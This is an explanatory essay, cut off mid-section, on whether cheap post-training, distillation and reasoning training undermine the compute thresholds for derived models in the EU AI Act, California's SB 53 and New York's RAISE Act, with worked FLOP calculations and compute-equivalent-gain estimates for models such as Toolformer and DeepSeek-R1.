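# Whether cheap post-training gains undermine compute thresholds for derived models

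## What compute thresholds count when a model is modified

A compute threshold is a rule that imposes legal duties based on how much computation went into training an AI model. The European Union, California and New York have each adopted one. These rules are simplest to apply when one company builds a model from scratch, but many models are made by training an existing model a little further, and are then used or released. People disagree about whether compute thresholds can work for these modified models, since a small amount of further training may change what a model can do by more than its share of the computation would suggest.

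### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). For a dense language model, meaning one in which every parameter takes part in processing every piece of text, a short formula gives a good estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model, and tokens are the words or parts of words in its training text. The factor of 6 is there because training takes roughly two operations per parameter to process each token (a multiplication and an addition) and roughly four more to work out how the parameter should change. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which comes to 6 × 3.8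 × 10⁹ × 3.3 × 10¹², or about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. A developer may instead multiply the number of chips by their running time, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed they achieve. The Commission accepts any method that is accurate to within 30%.

Pre-training is the first large training run, on a broad mass of data. Post-training is all the training that follows, including fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples) and reinforcement learning (training that rewards the model for good outputs). A derived model is made by modifying an existing model, called the base model. A downstream modifier is someone other than the original developer who makes a derived model. Some improvements, such as better prompts or access to software tools, involve no training and so add nothing to training compute.

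Regulators use compute as a stand-in for capability because it combines a model's size and the amount of its training data into one number, and larger models trained on more data have generally been more capable. Developers can also estimate compute before training begins, when there is no model to test. The Commission concedes, however, that compute is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

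A law can take account of later training in two ways, and the EU uses both. A cumulative rule adds the compute of the later training to that of the base model and compares the sum with a fixed threshold. A modification threshold applies to the later training alone. If that training exceeds some amount or share, the modified model, or its modifier, gets duties of its own. The cumulative rule determines which models the law covers, while the modification threshold mostly determines who is responsible for changes to a model.

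### The European Union

The cumulative rule is in Article 51(2) of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. It applies to general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. If the cumulative compute used to train such a model exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities" and so belongs to the class "with systemic risk". Its provider must then evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can also place a model below the threshold in this class.

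Under Recital 111, in the Act's explanatory preamble, the total includes computation used for activities meant to enhance a model's capabilities before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". The European Commission reads this broadly. If a developer has a model write 100 practice examples and trains on the best ten, the compute used to generate all 100 counts, unless the data are publicly accessible. If a developer starts from existing weights (the values of a model's parameters), the compute that produced those weights counts too. The Commission excludes evaluations, failed experiments and the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score outputs during reinforcement learning. In distillation, where a model is trained on the outputs of a stronger one, the Commission also excludes the compute used to train the stronger model, even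 though the distilled model can acquire abilities from it.

No modification threshold applies to the original provider. The Commission treats everything the provider does to a model after pre-training starts as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the provider's own fine-tuning adds to the model's cumulative compute and doesn't create a new model. A provider whose model starts below 10²⁵ FLOP must keep tracking that total and notify the Commission within two weeks of exceeding 10²⁵ FLOP or learning that it will.

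The Act has no provision on when downstream modifiers become providers in their own right, but the Commission addressed this in its July 2025 guidelines. A modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's "indicative criterion" for such a change is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission chose a share over a fixed amount because training on the same data takes more compute on a larger model, so the same modification could exceed a fixed threshold on a large model but not on a small one.

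Modifiers often cannot know how much compute was used to train the original model. If they cannot estimate it either, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) when the base model carries systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP (about 3.3 × 10²²) when it does not. The second threshold is based on the 10²³ FLOP above which the Commission generally regards a model as general-purpose. Oddly, someone modifying a base model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP would have to use more than 3.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to meet the criterion, but only a hundredth of that if the developer had kept the training compute secret.

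A modifier who becomes a provider has documentation and copyright duties limited to the modification. But if the base model carried systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier also takes on the heavier duties for models with systemic risk. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently reach the one-third threshold and calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking".

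It is unclear how much flexibility the word "indicative" allows. Under the guidelines' wording, a modification that used little compute but greatly changed a model's capabilities could arguably make the modifier a provider, because the underlying test is significant change and compute is only a sign of it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* is narrower. Under it, modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances", which the Commission identifies with crossing the one-third threshold. Neither document binds a court, but the Commission enforces the Act on the basis of the guidelines and has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

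*Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (September 2025), by lawyers at the firm Orrick, identified two further gaps. The guidelines left open whether successive modifications by the same modifier count together towards the one-third threshold. The lawyers advised modifiers to keep a running total in case they do. They also found no statement of who must keep a model's documentation current when a modification falls below the threshold. They tentatively concluded that the original provider must, although the Act gives it no right to be told what the modifier did.

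Two later events left these figures unchanged. The Commission formally adopted the guidelines in November 2025, and BioDiritto's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers* (2025), a summary of the adopted version, gives the same one-third threshold and fallback figures. The EU then amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026. The presumption in Article 51(2) still begins at 10²⁵ FLOP in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text of the Act as of 30 July.

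### California and New York

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, has a cumulative compute threshold that is ten times higher. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as a broadly trained, general model whose training used more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes the original training run and any compute the developer later uses for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material" changes to an earlier model.

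The duties fall on a "frontier developer", meaning a person who has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power in training it to meet the 10²⁶ specification. If a small company fine-tunes someone else's frontier model, the derived model may well be a frontier model, since the original run counts towards its total. But the company itself has used only a small fraction of that compute, so it seems not to be a frontier developer. This reading is more natural than the alternative, in which the company inherits the original run's compute because the specification includes it. The alternative would make the words about what the person has used almost redundant, and would require anyone who fine-tuned a frontier model as a hobby to give the state a transparency report.

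SB 53's threshold for modifications is qualitative, not numerical. Frontier developers must publish a new transparency report when they deploy a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also explain how they decide that a modification is substantial enough to require one. A powerful update by a frontier developer could therefore trigger a report even if it used little compute. Updates by anyone else could not trigger a report, but the law may cover them indirectly, because "deploying" a model includes making it available for others to modify, and large frontier developers must assess the foreseeable catastrophic risks of doing so. California's Department of Technology must make its first recommendations on updating the law's definitions by 1 January 2027.

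An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a covered model in its own right if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the first of two versions of the RAISE Act, defined a frontier model by 10²⁶ operations and a compute cost above $100 million. A model distilled from a frontier model also counted as one if its own compute cost exceeded $5 million, which was in effect a modification threshold set in dollars. But the act's duties applied only to developers who had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models, so they covered a large laboratory's distilled models but not a model that a newcomer distilled from a rival's for $6 million.

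New York has since removed the clause. The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the earlier article and adopted California's definitions almost word for word. Those definitions do not mention distillation. Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine conclude in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) that companies which only use, host or build applications on other people's models are not frontier developers. Their list does not mention fine-tuning, but New York's law has the same phrase as California's about compute that the person "has used", so the answer for fine-tuning is probably the same in both states.

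### One per cent more

For example, a base model with 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens has a training compute of 6 × 5 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the formula. Fine-tuning it on another 100 billion tokens adds 1%, or 3 × 10²³ FLOP, bringing the total to 3.03 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Rule | Compute that counts (FLOP) | Threshold (FLOP) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 51(2) | 3.03 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | Above, as the base model already was |
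| EU one-third criterion, base compute known | 3 × 10²³ | 10²⁵ | 3% of the threshold |
| EU one-third criterion, base compute unknown | 3 × 10²³ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 9% of the threshold |
| SB 53 and amended RAISE Act, is it a frontier model? | 3.03 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | Below, as the base model already was |
| SB 53 and amended RAISE Act, is the modifier a frontier developer? | 3 × 10²³ | 10²⁶ | 0.3% of the threshold |
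| SB 1047 (vetoed), fine-tuning clause | 3 × 10²³ | 3 × 10²⁵ | 1% of the threshold, and the base model was too small for the clause to apply |

The fine-tuning doesn't change anyone's legal position under any of these compute figures. In the EU, the original provider still has systemic-risk duties, and a downstream modifier has none unless the Commission goes beyond the compute criterion and considers the change in capability. The model remains outside the scope of the California and New York laws.

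Under a cumulative rule, an extra 1% of compute can push a model over the threshold only if the base model is already within about 1% of it. For the American threshold, the base model would have to have used between roughly 9.9 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations. Even then, it would be hard to establish that the model had crossed the threshold under a standard like the EU's, where an estimate of the total may be off by 30%. A cumulative total also doesn't reflect what the extra compute was used for, so training on a hundred billion tokens of virology adds the same amount as training on a hundred billion tokens of cookery.

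### The argument against thresholds for derived models

If small additions of compute always made small differences to capability, none of this would matter much. The case against compute thresholds starts from the claim that they do not, and it needs three premises:

1. A little post-training compute can add much capability.
2. The added capability is of the kind that thresholds exist to catch.
3. No workable compute figure for modifications would catch it.

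The conclusion is that compute thresholds fail for derived models.

Premise 1 is a question of measurement, and granting it does not settle premise 2, since a model might become much better at something that legislators had no reason to worry about. Premise 3 depends on the word "workable". A modification threshold of zero would catch every dangerous modification along with every harmless one, so the premise has to be that any figure low enough to catch the dangerous modifications would also catch far too many harmless ones. Because this premise is only about compute figures, someone could accept the whole argument and still favour a test like California's "substantially modified version", extended to downstream modifiers. The conclusion applies less strongly when the original developer modifies a model already above the line, because that developer's duties continue however little compute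 the new training uses. It applies most strongly in the two cases that the figures above miss, where the base model is below the line or the modifier is not the original developer.

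## How much capability a small amount of further training buys

Testing premise 1 requires a common unit of progress, because ten points on a maths test and ten points on a translation test are not the same amount of improvement. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposes training compute as that unit. It surveys post-training enhancements, which are techniques that improve a model after pre-training, whether or not they change its weights. For each one, it estimates how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement.

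### The compute-equivalent gain

They call this quantity the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) and define it in four steps:

1. Train a model as efficiently as possible with compute C, and measure its performance p without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance p* of a model trained with the same compute C and given the enhancement.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the enhancement would need to reach p*.
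4. Divide the two: CEG = C′/C.

A compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of 5 on a test means that the enhancement raised the score as much as five times the training compute would have. The enhancement may still be less useful overall than the extra compute, because more pre-training tends to improve most abilities and an enhancement may improve only one.

Step 3 is the hard one because published results rarely include a larger, unenhanced model with exactly the right score. Davidson and colleagues therefore often estimated only a lower bound. If a small enhanced model beats a large unenhanced one, the CEG is at least the large model's training compute divided by the small model's.

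The first case is Toolformer, a model that Schick and colleagues fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a question-answering system, a translator and a calendar. The base model, GPT-J, has 6 billion parameters and took about 1.5 × 10²² FLOP to train. The fine-tuning ran for 2,000 steps of 128 sequences, each 1,024 tokens long, or about 260 million tokens in total. At the usual estimate of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, it took roughly 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than 0.1% of the base model's training compute.

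Toolformer beat GPT-3, which was trained with about 20 times as much compute, on tests of factual knowledge, maths and questions about dates. Its compute-equivalent gain (CEG) on those tests is therefore above 20. On question answering, it beat a model trained with seven times its compute. On translation, it showed no significant improvement even though it could use a translation tool, so the CEG there is about 1. The tools account for part of the larger gains, since a model with a calculator doesn't have to be good at arithmetic.

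The survey's other enhancements that needed training include these:

| Enhancement | What the training did | Extra training compute | CEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Taught GPT-3 to answer questions using a web browser | About 0.01% | About 13 on long-form questions |
| Maths verifier | Taught a model to pick the best of 100 attempted solutions | About 0.05% | Above 26 on maths word problems |
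| Minerva | Trained Google's PaLM further on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 10% | Above 67 on two hard maths and science tests, about 5 on two easier ones |
| Orca | Trained a small model on explanations written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | About 2.5% | About 10 on a range of tests |
| Self-generated coding data | Trained a model on its own solutions to coding puzzles, after a program had checked them | About 0.04% | Above 22 on coding puzzles |
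| InstructGPT | Trained GPT-3 on human demonstrations and ratings | About 0.3% | Above 3,900 at following instructions, above 130 on some language tests, none on many others |

The share of compute is a poor guide to the gain. Minerva's share was about a thousand times WebGPT's, but its CEG was lower on the two easier tests. The table also leaves out the extra compute needed to use the verifier. Generating and rating 100 solutions makes each answer take about 200 times as much compute.

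Other enhancements in the survey involve no training. Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out its reasoning step by step, had a CEG of about 9 on several reasoning tests. An agent scaffold (a program that lets a model act, check the result and try again) lifted GPT-3.5 above GPT-4 on a coding test, for a CEG above 10. It used about 80 times the inference compute. These enhancements are a reason to doubt that training compute measures what a deployed system can do, but they are not evidence for premise 1, which is about further training.

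### How far to trust the early figures

Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and say they have little confidence in any single estimate. Two of their estimates, for Toolformer and Orca, compare models from different families, which differ in data and design as well as compute. The Toolformer estimate, for example, compares GPT-J with GPT-3. In other cases the larger model was badly trained for its size. The largest PaLM model was trained on too little data, which made the compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of chain-of-thought prompting look too high, because a well-trained model using the same compute would have performed better. They found smaller gains when they recalculated the CEG with newer models.

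The largest CEG estimates are the least reliable. Human raters' preference for InstructGPT's answers gave a CEG of 3,900, but InstructGPT had been trained to optimise for raters' preferences. A CEG can also be high because extra compute barely raises the score on a particular test, so that almost any improvement equates to a huge increase in compute. Fitting a trend line to Minerva's results on hard maths problems, with a vote among many answers added, gave a CEG of 1.2 million, and Davidson and colleagues consider some of the estimates from this method implausible. Researchers who invent a technique also have an incentive to report the tests on which it does best.

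The data could not show whether a gain measured on a small model carries over to a large one, or what happens when someone combines several enhancements, and a regulator would want to know both. Small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools at all, and chain-of-thought prompting usually helps larger models more. Davidson and colleagues suspect that combining enhancements brings diminishing returns. One of their cases is consistent with this, since six techniques for improving AlphaCode, a model for programming contests, had a combined CEG of only about 6.

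Gains that apply across many tasks may also be smaller. In *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute* (2022), Tay and colleagues at Google briefly continued PaLM's training with a different objective, in which the model also had to fill in missing stretches of text. At the largest size, the result matched the finished PaLM across a range of language tasks with about half the compute, a CEG of about 2. That is a large gain for 0.1% extra compute, but far below a CEG of 20.

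By 2023, fine-tuning with less than 1% of the original training compute had repeatedly improved a particular skill as much as training the model with several times the compute would have. It was much less clear whether fine-tuning could improve many skills at once by as much.

### DeepSeek-R1 and its base model

These models are now several generations old. The most important change since then has been reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning to reward a model for reaching correct answers. The model learns to write out long chains of reasoning, check them and start again when they fail. OpenAI released the first such model, o1, in 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025. R1 is a better test of premise 1 because DeepSeek published the cost of both the base model and the further training.

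According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the base model took 2.783 million GPU-hours (hours of running time on one chip), almost all of it for pre-training. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), put the further training at 147,000 GPU-hours. Of these, 101,000 went on R1-Zero, an experimental version trained by reinforcement learning alone, 5,000 on creating training examples and 41,000 on R1 itself. The share is therefore:

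147,000 / 2,783,000 ≈ 5.3%

The capability gain can be read from GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology. DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary chat model built on the same base, scored 59.1%, and R1 scored 71.5%, a rise of 12.4 points. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, found that above 10²⁴ FLOP scores on this test rose by around 12 points for every tenfold increase in training compute, among models released up to 2024. Putting the two together gives:

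CEG ≈ 10^(12.4/12) ≈ 11

So about 5% more compute raised the score as much as using roughly eleven times the compute would have. R1-Zero scored even higher, at 75.8%, which by the same method gives a CEG of about 25 for 3.6% more compute. But it was less usable, because it mixed English with Chinese in its reasoning and was much worse than V3 at following formatting instructions.

This calculation is rough. The slope comes from models by many companies, and their scores vary widely around it. DeepSeek-V2 scored 42% with about 10²⁴ FLOP, while the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 33% with an estimated twenty times as much. R1's CEG would be about 5 if the true slope were 18 points per tenfold increase in compute, and about 36 if it were 8 points. R1's share of the FLOP was probably below its 5.3% share of GPU-hours, because reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating text, which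 usually makes poorer use of a chip than pre-training does. The total leaves out preparatory experiments on a smaller model.

V3 is also an awkward baseline because DeepSeek had already trained it on material from an earlier model in the R1 series. V3's score therefore includes some of the benefit of reasoning training, so the calculation understates the gain. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) gives this as one reason the step from V3 to R1 is hard to measure.

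The most serious confound is answer length. DeepSeek tested V3 with a limit of 8,192 tokens per answer and R1 with a limit of 32,768. On problems from 2024 mathematics contests, R1 used an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning, more than V3's limit for a whole answer. Part of the apparent gain from training therefore comes from inference compute, the computation used each time the model answers a question.

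Longer answers are not enough by themselves, however. On the same contest problems, GPT-4o, which had no reasoning training, solved 24.7%, while R1 solved 61.8%. Giving GPT-4o 16 attempts at each problem and taking the most common answer hardly helped, although it then used more tokens than R1. The training seems to make the extra tokens useful. It is reasonable to count the whole gain in a rule about training compute, since anyone who has R1 can let it write long answers, but not in a claim about how much cleverer the training made the model.

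On the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), R1 solved 75% of the problems and V3 solved 22%. The questions appeared after R1's training, so memorisation is a less likely explanation for the gap.

The gain was also uneven. On the 2024 AIME, R1 doubled V3's score from 39.2% to 79.8%. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, the score rose only from 42.0% to 49.2%. DeepSeek attributes this smaller gain to having done little reinforcement learning on software engineering. R1 did slightly worse than V3 at following formatting instructions and answering Chinese factual questions.

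### Other reasoning models

The same pattern appears in models from other companies, though the amount of compute used for their further training is less certain. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI fitted a curve relating pre-training compute to test scores within a family of models, and used it to estimate how much compute an ordinary model would have needed to match its reasoning counterpart. For o1 against GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond, they estimated a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of about 9. Their estimates across several tests and pairs of models ranged from 1 to 100, with a central figure of about 10. They think the reasoning models most likely used less than 20% more training compute than their counterparts, but the companies have not published the figures.

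Ho and Berg also tried to separate the effect of training from that of longer thinking. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, and they assumed that it was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. Training and extended thinking then contributed about equally, so a total CEG of 10 would be the product of two factors of about 3. This split probably still overstates the effect of training. With extended thinking turned off, Claude 3.7 still wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, so some of the gain attributed to training came from longer answers.

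Their check on breadth is perhaps more important for premise 1. Among the tests for which Epoch AI had scores for both kinds of model, only about a tenth showed essentially no improvement, and most of the others rose by more than five points. The tests that lagged included creative writing and guessing where a photograph was taken. These gains are much broader than Toolformer's, which were large on some tests and absent on others. The comparison may still overstate reasoning models' gains, because tests usually have answers that a program can check, and this kind of training works best on such tasks.

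There is still little evidence on post-training as a whole. Epoch AI's 2026 collection of software progress estimates listed three for post-training: the 2023 survey by Davidson and colleagues, the work of Ho and Berg, and an informal figure from Anthropic of a threefold gain per year, for which the company gave no reasoning. None of them comes from the kind of experiment Davidson and colleagues had recommended, which trains the same model with and without an enhancement at several sizes.

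### Training on a stronger model's answers

Distillation takes even less compute. DeepSeek fine-tuned several smaller open models on about 805,000 examples, most of them worked solutions sampled from its own reasoning model. One was Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The examples averaged 5,355 tokens, and the model was trained on them two or three times, for a total of 9 to 13 billion tokens. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives Qwen2.5's pre-training total as 18 trillion tokens. Because the number of parameters is the same in both stages, fine-tuning added only 0.05% to 0.07% to the original compute.

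The distilled model scored 62.1% on GPQA Diamond and 72.6% on the 2024 AIME. The chat version of Qwen2.5-72B, from the same family but with more than twice the parameters, scored 49.0% and 23.3%. If both base models were trained on the same amount of text, the CEG is at least 2.25 (72/32). That bound is very loose because the gaps in scores are so large, and applying Epoch AI's slope would give a CEG of about 28 for GPQA Diamond. As in the R1 comparison, the difference in permitted answer length affects the result.

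Two of DeepSeek's experiments have better controls. In the first, the team behind *DeepSeek-R1* took the same Qwen base model and gave it more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning in place of distillation. It reached 55.0% on GPQA Diamond and 47.0% on the AIME, well short of the distilled version on both, and the researchers describe the computing power that such runs need as enormous. In the second, the V3 team trained an older model, DeepSeek-V2.5, with and without reasoning data derived from R1:

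| Test | Score without | Score with | Average answer length without | Average answer length with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 31.1% | 37.4% | 718 tokens | 783 tokens |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 74.6% | 83.2% | 769 tokens | 1,510 tokens |

The programming score rose by 6.3 points while the answers grew by only 9%, which is the clearest evidence that longer answers don't explain all of these gains. In mathematics the answers doubled in length, so it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from length alone.

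Fine-tuning on a very small set of examples can be enough to improve a model's reasoning. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues fine-tuned the chat version of Qwen2.5-32B on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by one of Google's Gemini models. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, or about seven GPU-hours. The resulting model solved 50% of the 2024 AIME math problems, about twice the score DeepSeek had reported for the chat version of the larger Qwen2.5-72B.

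These shares look so small partly because they exclude the compute that trained the stronger model and, usually, the compute that generated its answers. Epoch AI makes this point about measures of software progress in general, and the EU's guidelines also exclude the stronger model's training compute. The gains from distillation are also limited, since it mostly helps weaker models catch up with an existing one and does little to advance the frontier.

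The gain from a given amount of further training also depends on the base model. DeepSeek's early attempts at reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful improvement on the AIME, because the models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Larger models improved substantially. A later experiment succeeded with a 7-billion-parameter model that already specialised in mathematics.

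### When further training stops being small

Post-training is growing quickly at the large developers. DeepSeek used 5,000 GPU-hours to post-train V3, about 0.2% of the model's total. R1, released about a month later, used 147,000 on the same base, almost thirty times as many. Seven times R1's amount would exceed a third of the base model's compute, which is the EU's criterion for downstream modifiers, and nineteen times would equal the base model's compute.

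OpenAI used less total training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5. Edelman, Denain and colleagues at Epoch AI (2025) attribute this to OpenAI's decision to scale up post-training on a smaller model. The share of training compute that leading companies now use for post-training is not public, and Epoch AI concluded in 2026 that there was too little data to work out a trend.

More compute in this stage does not produce a predictable gain in capability either. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Khatri and colleagues found that improvements to the training method change how steeply performance climbs as a run gets longer. Two developers who each add 20% more compute could therefore get quite different gains.

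This growth weakens premise 1 for developers at the frontier, because much of their work now happens in training runs large enough for a compute threshold to cover. It weakens the premise less for developers who follow behind them, although the gains that take the least compute depend on someone else having already done the compute-heavy training. DeepSeek used 147,000 GPU-hours to train R1's reasoning. Once R1 existed, training a 32-billion-parameter model on its worked solutions could bring that model most of the way to R1's score on competition maths, using well under a thousandth of the compute that had originally gone into the smaller model.

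## Whether those gains defeat the purpose of a threshold

Thresholds exist to give regulators early notice of models that could do large-scale harm. Premise 2 therefore holds only if post-training that uses little compute produces models that a regulator would have wanted to examine but that the threshold does not cover. Higher test scores alone don't show that it does.

### Hooker's critique

The best-known case against compute thresholds is Sara Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Hooker, who then ran the AI company Cohere's research lab, calls the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Her main complaint is that training FLOP leave out much of what makes a deployed model capable. A developer can have a model write many answers and keep the best, let it look things up, give it whole books to read, or train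 it on a stronger model's output. These techniques add little to the model's total training FLOP, but she thinks they can change its risk dramatically.

She also points to small models overtaking large ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily beats Falcon 180B. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, the best daily scores among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from an average of 38.59% to 77.15% in two years. These scores are weaker evidence than they look because they are grouped by parameter count, while a threshold counts FLOP. A small model trained on far more text may have used more compute than its predecessors, which would raise its FLOP total. The scores also reflect every kind of improvement, including better pre-training data, so they can't show how much of the gain came from further training that used little compute.

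Hooker's other objections concern measurement. Developers often release a model between stages of training and other people continue training it, which makes the total compute hard to count. Developers also have a reason to stay under a threshold once it has legal consequences. Her example is the 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, which set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. A developer could avoid that threshold by keeping such data just under half of the total. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy primer that draws on her essay, repeats the warning about gaming. The EU has since provided much of the guidance on counting that she found missing, but a downstream modifier still may not know how much compute the base model took.

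Hooker cites Davidson and colleagues for the claim that "inference-time compute" can improve performance by "between 5x and 20x". But Davidson and colleagues measured the factor by which training compute would have to increase to give the same improvement, which was above 5 for most of the enhancements and above 20 for some. By Epoch AI's slope for GPQA Diamond, a 5x to 20x increase in training compute would add about 8 to 16 points, far less than a fivefold increase in score. The gains also don't all come from inference-time compute, since several of the techniques involve fine-tuning and most don't make the model much more expensive to run.

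Hooker's conclusion still holds after the correction, and it is somewhat stronger for derived models. If the gains had all come from heavy computation at inference, users would have to repeat that computation for every answer. A gain from fine-tuning stays in the weights, so it is available to anyone who has them. But the correction does undercut the impression that capability is multiplying while compute stays constant. Gains equivalent to five to twenty times the training compute matter mostly for base models within a little over one order of magnitude of the threshold.

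Hooker proposes that the threshold should move with the models released each year, so that regulators examine perhaps the top 5 to 10 per cent. The EU similarly defines the risk of poverty relative to others, as an income below 60% of the median. She would also rank models by an index that combines compute with other measures, including specialised tests for whatever risks the government has named. Such an index could catch a derived model that had become dangerous with little additional compute, but only if somebody tested it, and testing would be expensive because so many people publish fine-tuned models. A percentile also measures only rank, so if every model became more dangerous in the same year, the same share would still escape examination.

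Hooker has since extended the argument to the industry's spending. In her essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, she argues that the relationship between training compute and performance is uncertain and changing fast. According to Dubach (2026), in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, the essay repeats the comparison of Falcon with Llama and argues that scaling laws reliably predict only pre-training loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text), not performance on tasks. Hooker now has a commercial stake in small models. Her start-up, Adaption Labs, has raised $50 million to pursue them, Kahn (2026) reports in *Former Cohere exec Sara Hooker has raised $50 million*.

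### The threshold as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept much of this in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), the main defence of thresholds. Compute correlates with how well a model predicts text, which correlates with capability, which correlates with risk. None of these correlations is tight, so they call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". But they disagree with Hooker about what a threshold is for, and think it should be a first filter. A developer whose model crosses it should notify the regulator and test the model, and the results should determine which precautions the developer must take. The filter has to use a number that developers can estimate before training and that cloud providers can check without seeing the model, and they find no better candidate than compute.

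Using a compute threshold as a filter for later tests answers well the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models, because once a harmless model passes the tests, its developer can drop the extra duties. It does little to address the worry about derived models, which is that the filter will miss dangerous ones and nobody will have to run the later tests on them.

Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute. They argue that scaling laws describe pre-training and that measuring every fine-tuned version again would be a heavy burden. They also thought fine-tuning was too small to matter, since it usually used about 1% as much compute as pre-training, but this reason has weakened as post-training has grown. They suggest that regulators allow for future enhancements by setting the threshold about an order of magnitude lower than they otherwise would, as a safety buffer. DeepSeek-R1's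 reasoning training would have used up that whole buffer, because it improved performance on GPQA Diamond by as much as a roughly elevenfold increase in compute would have.

Enhancements make a model more capable in absolute terms, but Heim and Koessler think they are unlikely to let it "leapfrog" models pre-trained with orders of magnitude more compute. Developers can usually apply the same enhancements to larger models, and some enhancements work better on them.

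DeepSeek's distilled version of Qwen2.5-32B is a reasonable test. Its base model took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, well below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The distilled model scored nearly twice as high on GPQA Diamond as the June 2023 version of GPT-4, which used an estimated 2 × 10²⁵. Distillation accounts for only part of that gap, because the ordinary chat version of Qwen2.5-72B scored 16 points higher than GPT-4, probably with less than half the compute. GPT-4 had also received no reasoning training.

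Inference compute can also change which model performs better. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) report in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* that a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters performed on par with OpenAI's o3-mini by using a new technique for applying more inference compute. They also report that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's Gemini 3 on several prominent tests by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens, although they consider Gemini 3 the better model overall.

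None of these cases quite refutes Heim and Koessler, because some of the compute gaps are unknown or smaller than they had in mind, and the models did not all get the same enhancements. But the order clearly holds less well on particular tests, or when only the smaller model is enhanced. Someone who wants to misuse an open model can choose both the task and the enhancement.

The claim is also about relative capability, while the thresholds are fixed amounts of compute. If enhancements improve every model equally, the ranking stays the same, but a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP may now be able to do the things that worried legislators in models trained with 10²⁵. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so a stable ranking is a fair defence of the EU's threshold on the Act's own terms. It is a poor defence if the concern is that a model could help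 someone build a biological weapon, because a model that can do so is dangerous even if larger models can help more.

### Elicitation or new ability

Further training may give a model a new ability, or only bring out one the base model already had. Researchers call the second case elicitation. The difference affects whom a regulator should examine. If the base model had the ability, a thorough test of that model could have found it, and the original developer could be held responsible for it, but if the ability is new, somebody has to examine the derived model.

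To tell the two apart, researchers give a model many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the share of problems that the model solves at least once in k attempts. For a single problem that the model solves with probability p on each attempt:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

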